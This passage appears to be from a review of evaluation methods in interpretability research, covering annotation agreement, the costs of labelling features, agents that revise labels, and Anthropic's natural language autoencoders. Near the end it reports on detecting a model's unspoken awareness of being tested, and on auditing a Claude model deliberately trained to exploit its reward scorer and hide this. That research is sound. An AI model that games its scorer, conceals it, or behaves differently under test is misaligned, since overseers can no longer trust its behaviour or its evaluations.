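People also find this kind of coding difficult. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked at whether papers state the assumptions their causal claims need. For example, a patching study usually has to assume that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. One person coded ten papers, and then two people separately coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details.

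| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could prove the claim wrong? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it treat a good score as proof of a cause? | 77% | 0.43 |

These figures suggest that the models' disagreements in the pilot were partly due to the task, although the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the categories differ. Kappa for assumptions was low mainly because the two people disagreed about whether an ordinary remark about limitations counts as a partial statement of assumptions. Krippendorff's alpha was lower still, at 0.14, which happens when one person uses a category much more often than the other.

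The counts depend on how the team resolves such disagreements. If the team keeps the more favourable answer, 19 of the 30 papers treat a good score as proof of a cause, compared with 26 if it keeps the less favourable one. When another person recoded the papers, kappa with the earlier strict verdicts was only 0.25 on this question and 0.08 on assumptions.

Lin and Liu consider their most solid finding to be that none of the 30 papers has a section dedicated to its assumptions. However, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely show whether a paper has one. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because its coder also searched the main texts and found no such section, though it had only one coder and a hand-picked sample.

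Lin and Liu also handle causal wording differently from Joshi and colleagues. They do not count "causal intervention" as an explicit causal claim when a paper uses it only as the name of a method. A looser rule would move three of the ten papers to a stronger category, including the Anthropic studies that introduced the Arabic script and Golden Gate Bridge features. Researchers who code claims should therefore publish their rule for such cases and show how the totals change under the alternative.

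### Coding what papers report about their annotators

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, carried out the kind of human comparison that the pilot lacks. They wanted to know how papers in computational linguistics describe human annotation, such as who the annotators were, how they were trained and how well they agreed. Before using a model on a large scale, they built a reference set:

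1. At least two people independently coded each paper, using 26 categories with fixed definitions.
2. They discussed their disagreements, and a third person decided any that remained.
3. Six language models coded the same papers, and the team compared their answers with the agreed ones.
4. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then coded 1,603 other papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks.

The reference set covers 72 tasks in 41 papers. Alpha was 0.585 between people and 0.606 between Gemini and the agreed answers. Agreed answers contain fewer mistakes than one person's, so the higher figure does not mean that Gemini was better than a person. Between Gemini and the individual coders, alpha was 0.602, but Gemini gave exactly the same answer as a coder only 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent for two people. On these papers, Gemini seems to be roughly as consistent with a person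 as another person is.

The papers in the reference set are probably easier than those in the large set. The team started with 61 papers and dropped 20 because people either could not agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or found its structure too complicated. The large set will include papers like these, and nobody knows how well Gemini handles them.

Agreement also varied by category. Alpha between people was above 0.8 for facts that papers state explicitly, such as payment and the choice of agreement measure, but lower for judgements such as whether the annotators were experts. The pilot has the same pattern, since a paper normally names its method but leaves the reader to judge how strong a claim its wording makes. An overall alpha can therefore hide differences in reliability between categories.

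Only 18.7 per cent of the annotation tasks came with information on annotator training, and only 34.1 per cent came with the guidelines. Papers that used people to evaluate models gave less detail than papers that used them to create datasets. These results are relevant to human studies of feature labels because checking labels is a form of evaluation. The four rating studies from 2024 had similar omissions.

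Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that studies using language-model annotators report the exact model version, prompts, decision rules, treatment of long texts, sampling settings, validation procedure and the evidence for each answer. Joshi and colleagues document much of this in their pilot but do not validate the model's annotations against human annotations.

Using only human coders does not guarantee good evidence of agreement. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), five people coded 284 papers on how researchers evaluate generated text. They practised until they reached 73 per cent agreement, then each coded a separate batch of papers. The agreement figures come from five practice papers, so they can't show whether a coder's standards changed over the following weeks. The team could have checked this with little extra work by including a few shared papers in each batch.

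### Checking claims against evidence

The pilot's codebook treats "encodes" the same way wherever it appears. With the prompt published in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), a language model instead checks each claim against an evidence sheet drawn from a paper's methods, experiments and related work. The model labels each claim as supported, overstated, contradicted, outside what the sheet covers, or an interpretation that the results neither confirm nor refute. The authors' opinion does not count as evidence, even if the sheet repeats it.

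With this approach, "the model encodes number" would not automatically be coded as overstated. The judge could consider several experiments together and label the statement an interpretation. But the verdict would depend on judgement that cannot be reduced to a word list, so the judge's agreement with people needs testing even more than in the pilot.

Averaging the verdicts of several models can make agreement look better than it is. *RIGOURATE* (2026) uses eight models to annotate overstatement and evidence in papers. To test the consensus on the authors' own statements, it left out one model at a time and compared the new consensus with the full one, and alpha was at least 0.98. This shows that no single model determines the result, but not that the models agree with one another. If all eight models gave random scores, the average of all eight would still correlate at about 0.94 with the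 average of any seven, because the two averages share seven scores.

A claim can also fit the reported evidence but rest on a number that others cannot reproduce. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that runs the code behind interpretability research and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. In one project by an AI agent, a reported correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 when the evaluation agent repeated the experiment. The original calculation had used only some of the examples.

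The agent's answers matched those of human experts more than 80 per cent of the time. When it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average, worse than tossing a coin for each question. This was partly because the restricted versions were too quick to give projects failing marks. The full agent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, plus 51 that they missed. However, only one person assessed each project, and all three assessors co-wrote the study, so it has no measure of agreement between humans to compare with the 80 per cent.

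## Cost and coverage when pipelines are applied to more models and tasks

Three people could assess the 30 projects in Bai and colleagues' study, but nobody can read a million feature labels, so teams that label whole models rely on automatic scores and small samples. The size of such a run shows how many labels a pipeline can produce and at what cost, but it isn't evidence that the labels are right. In OpenAI's 2023 run, only about one label in 300 scored 0.8 or more.

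### What a label costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated that using Llama 3.1 70B to label a million features would cost $200. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, spent about $50 on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, with $5 going to labels and $45 to scoring. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, measured costs on 26 features, both for a single label and for an agent that tests and revises its labels.

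| Work | Model | Year | Per feature | Per million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label (estimate) | Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | $0.0002 | $200 |
| One label | GPT-4o mini | 2026 | $0.0002 | $200 |
| Label tested and revised by an agent | GPT-4o mini | 2026 | $0.0061 | $6,100 |
| One label | GPT-4.1 | 2025 | $0.0093 | $9,300 |
| Detection and fuzzing scores | GPT-4.1 | 2025 | $0.083 | $83,300 |

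The GPT-4.1 labels cost about 46 times Paulo and colleagues' estimate. Both pipelines give the explainer 40 snippets of about 32 tokens each, so the model's price probably accounts for most of the difference. Scoring cost nine times as much as labelling because each feature needed 200 test items, 100 for detection and 100 for fuzzing.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also project the agent's cost for newer models, up to $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4. These projections look too low. For GPT-4o mini, the projected cost is $0.0019 per feature, but the measured cost was $0.0061. The agent used 16,867 tokens per feature, which would cost $0.0025 even if every token were billed at the cheaper input rate. If the GPT-5.4 projection is off by the same factor, the agent would cost about $0.40 per feature, or $400,000 for a million features.

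### A budget for a million features

Suppose a team wants GPT-4.1 labels for a million features, at the 2025 prices in the table. It can score every label or only a random 1 per cent. Either way, it needs people to audit some labels so that it can correct the scorer's errors. The earlier example of such a correction used 10,000 machine verdicts and needed about 340 audited labels for a standard error of 2 percentage points. If two people each spend five minutes judging a label and earn $30 an hour, the audit costs $5 per label.

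| Step | Score every label | Score 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | $9,300 | $9,300 |
| Detection and fuzzing | $83,300 | $800 |
| Human audit | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Total | $94,300 | $11,800 |

The cheaper plan is enough to estimate the average quality of the labels. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 0.0015. Another $82,500 would buy a separate score for each label, but those scores may be too unreliable for looking up a particular feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a feature's score on one draw of examples poorly predicted its score on the next. It would be better to score the 1 per cent sample on five different draws first, for about $4,200, to measure how reliable individual scores are before paying for a million of them.

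The audit is cheap in this budget because its size does not depend on the total number of labels, but it would grow with the number of groups the team wants to compare. Estimating each of 20 layers separately with the same precision would require about 20 times as many audited labels, or $34,000 and more than 1,100 hours of work.

### Features that drop out

A price per million features holds only if every feature fires often enough to label. A pipeline that shows the explainer 40 active snippets and saves another 100 for the scorer needs at least 140 per feature. Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, and 30 per cent of its features fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 15 per cent. For a 16,000-feature SAE, it was about 10 per cent on the web text. They suggest that the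 larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data.

A team can cover more features by running more text through the model, but a feature that fires on one token in ten million would need well over a billion tokens. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test needed only 15 snippets per feature and still had to leave out features that fired too rarely.

Papers should report how many features the pipeline started with. If a pipeline drops 30 per cent of features and 80 per cent of the remaining labels pass a test, only 56 per cent of all features have a label that passed. The dropped features respond to rare text, so they are not a random sample, and a researcher looking for signs of unusual behaviour may care about them most.

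### Using public labels for a new task

Labels are more useful if other teams can reuse them. Neuronpedia makes this easy with bulk exports and an API that returns the stored label, if there is one, for a given model, layer, SAE and feature number.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tried this for a task that the labels were not written for. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Just before the model gave its rating, they recorded which SAE features were active. They then picked out the features that fired disproportionately on summaries that experts had rated well or badly. For Gemma, there were 140 such features, and Neuronpedia had the following labels for them:

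| Subject of the label | Features |
|---|---|
| Numbers or quantities | 36 |
| Code or markup | 21 |
| Greetings and conversation openers | 6 |
| Other topics with no evident link to judging text | 50 |
| No label | 27 |

Even a loose keyword search matched only 13 per cent of the entries to the four criteria, and most matches were accidental. For example, "code structure delimiters" matched because it contains the word "structure". For Qwen, Neuronpedia had no labels for the layer that Haldar and colleagues used in their main analysis.

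The features carry information about quality. A simple classifier using the features selected for fluency agreed with the experts at an alpha of 0.56, while Gemma's own fluency ratings had an alpha of −0.42. Part of this gain comes from training the classifier on expert ratings, but a classifier trained on the same ratings with only Gemma's output probabilities as input reached just 0.38.

The labels may still correctly describe what the features do on ordinary web text, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote them from the strongest examples there. Some of the labels about numbers also make sense when Gemma judges summaries, because it was about to write a number from 1 to 5. To find out what the features do in that task, someone would have to label them again using its text. New labels and scores for all 140 features would cost about $13 at GPT-4.1 prices.

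A related problem appears in the labels from Andrylie and colleagues, who selected features that fire mainly on one language. Their paper shows labels for two English-specific features. One describes conversational fragments and filler words, the other describes structural elements such as numbers and dates, and neither mentions English. If all the examples given to the explainer are in English, they contain no evidence that the language matters.

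Tatsat and Shater (2026) treat public labels with more caution. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they use SAE features to predict whether an AI agent is about to need an external tool, such as a search engine. They generate their own labels for the most predictive features and use Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. This is sensible, but the check is weaker when both labels come from the same examples, and Neuronpedia is one of their sources of examples. Testing the labels on text from the agent's own tasks would be more informative.

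### Agents that test and revise labels

HYVE, the agent that plans interventions on circuits, works on a few dozen components at a time. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent for much larger sets of SAE features. It starts from a one-shot label and writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs these through the model and scores the label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It then revises the label based on the weakest scores and tests it again, for up to four rounds. If two labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

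In one case, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent's revised labels all added that the text is in informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each feature's labels by their average position on the seven measures to see how often revision helps. A revised label came first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. They conclude that revision consistently beats one-shot labelling.

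These figures are much weaker evidence for revision than they appear, because up to four revised labels are compared with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80 per cent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original label did better than a typical revision. A fair comparison would fix the agent's final label and test it against the original on new texts, where two equally good labels would each win 50 per cent of the time.

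The rankings are also noisy. Two of the revised labels for the French feature have almost the same wording and meaning, but they got opposite results. The feature was clearly more active on the texts that should activate it when the agent wrote the texts for one label (a standardised difference of 1.39), but less active on them when it wrote the texts for the other (−0.72). This difference must come mainly from which texts the agent happened to write.

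The agent may be more useful for finding components than for labelling them. Researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons that help close quotation marks in a small model trained on Python code. The agent's search method found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed another because that neuron fires on both single and double quotes, and the method searched for neurons that distinguish between them.

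### Goodfire's neuron descriptions

Agents have also led researchers to reconsider neurons, which much of the field had abandoned for SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used agents to run experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one. Neurons have one clear advantage for reproducibility, which is that they are part of the model. Two teams that study the same model will therefore describe the same components, whereas two SAEs may have quite different features.

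Tigges and colleagues focus on the neurons' strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent. They found that most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the model comes from this range. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given a description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
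- Given a description, a language model predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Putting the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones recovered 73 per cent of the damage from switching the neuron off.
- From a description, a language model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test easy because it contains few near misses. Suppose a neuron fires only on mentions of Colorado, but its description is "US states". A scorer using that description would correctly label every passage on which the neuron fires. If 5 per cent of random passages mention some other state, the scorer would mislabel only those, and its accuracy on an equal mix of firing and random passages would be 97.5 per cent.

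The second test is much harder to pass with a description like this, because a scorer that predicted strong activations on "Wyoming" would add errors where the real neuron is inactive. The 73 per cent is a share of the damage that could be restored, which is less than the total damage. If switching off a neuron reduced the model's performance by 10 units and at most 8 could be restored, a score of 73 per cent would mean restoring about 5.8. The result also applies only to strong activations, so it does not show how well the descriptions fit the rest.

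Four days after the study appeared, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that everything depends on the texts used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so descriptions that work on familiar text may not be much help. The reply asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and proposes harder material:

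- sequences with a made-up pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random words strung together
- tokens that are known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

It also suggests comparing each explanation with what a person could predict from reading the prompt alone. The reply contains no experiments, so it does not show that the descriptions would fail. But Haldar and colleagues' results make the concern more plausible, since accurate labels from web text helped little in understanding how a model judges summaries. Anyone with the descriptions could run the same detection test on these five kinds of text to see how far the 95 per cent figure falls.

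### Descriptions of single activations

A feature's label is meant to hold for every text on which the feature fires. Anthropic has developed an alternative that describes the model's state at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, called the verbaliser, receives the activations **h** at a token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to work out **h**. Training rewards both for a close match, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

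FVE = 1 − (average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²) / (average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

Here **ĥ** is the reconstruction and **h̄** is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0. The Claude versions reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, the team first trains both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This keeps the text readable, but it may also bias the verbaliser towards the kind of guesses Claude makes.

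The method takes a lot of compute to run because the descriptions can't be reused for other text. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means writing 5 million tokens. Describing about 145 such conversations would use as many tokens as writing Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's one-shot labels for a million features. The main stage of training also took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors for Gemma 3 27B.

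### How Anthropic checked the descriptions

To check whether the text contained a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the edit succeeded only about half the time.

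The descriptions often contain false claims. On a passage about Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the claims against the original texts, those about the general theme were correct more often than those about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training even though the reconstructions kept improving, so a better FVE doesn't show that individual claims have become more reliable.

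These checks compare statements about the text with the text itself. They don't cover the most interesting statements, which are about what the model has inferred but not written, such as that it is being tested. For these, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the statements appear when they should. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if a language model found a reference to being tested in at least one description. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of conversations were counted as aware. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its own output. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

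Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand, and 97 per cent of their verdicts matched the language model's. This supports the grading, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are right about the model. With 50 descriptions per conversation, wrongly flagging just 1 per cent of descriptions would also make 39 per cent of conversations count as aware. Better evidence comes from 50 ordinary coding conversations, of which only two were flagged, both about designing evaluations. The team uses this 4 per cent to estimate background noise. But with a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent, so results just above 5 per cent are weak evidence of awareness.

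Other teams can repeat the method on open models, because Anthropic has released the training code and several trained versions. Neuronpedia hosts versions for a Llama and a Gemma model, with a warning that the explanations may be incorrect. The verbaliser samples its words at random, so two runs on the same activation usually give different text. Researchers should therefore save the descriptions they used and report which claims recur when they sample again.

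### Whole networks or narrower questions

Whether it makes sense to label millions of components depends on what the labels are for. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues for studying whole networks directly, neuron by neuron. Cammarata helped to lead OpenAI's 2023 labelling study, which found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at Goodfire, the estimates for neurons' positive and negative sides, counted separately, were very different:

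- about 90 per cent have one main job
- about 7 per cent have two related jobs
- 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood

Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions developed from one original function. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

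The essay describes the percentages as rough and dependent on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Deciding what counts as a single job is a matter of judgement, like the decision Liu and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed on. Until two people have sorted the same neurons independently, the 90 per cent is hard to compare with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, which came from an automatic score.

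In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It now measures progress by results on test tasks that stand in for those problems. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, cites as one influence Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

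A team with such a goal needs only a few labels that are accurate on the text it cares about, rather than one for every feature. As the summary study shows, it may have to write these itself. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, however, argues that if methods have to beat simpler alternatives on a task, the field will keep whatever raises the score, even if it explains nothing. The post says natural language autoencoders fail in two ways, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement and the statement may be invented.

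Anthropic used the task-based approach to test the autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, while SAE features did not reliably help.

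Even this result depends on a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which decided whether each agent's report had identified the cause. Two authors graded 22 reports and adjusted the instructions until Claude's verdicts matched theirs, so the match on those 22 can't show how accurate Claude was on the others. If they had graded another set of reports after finalizing the instructions, they could have measured that accuracy with a few more hours' work.
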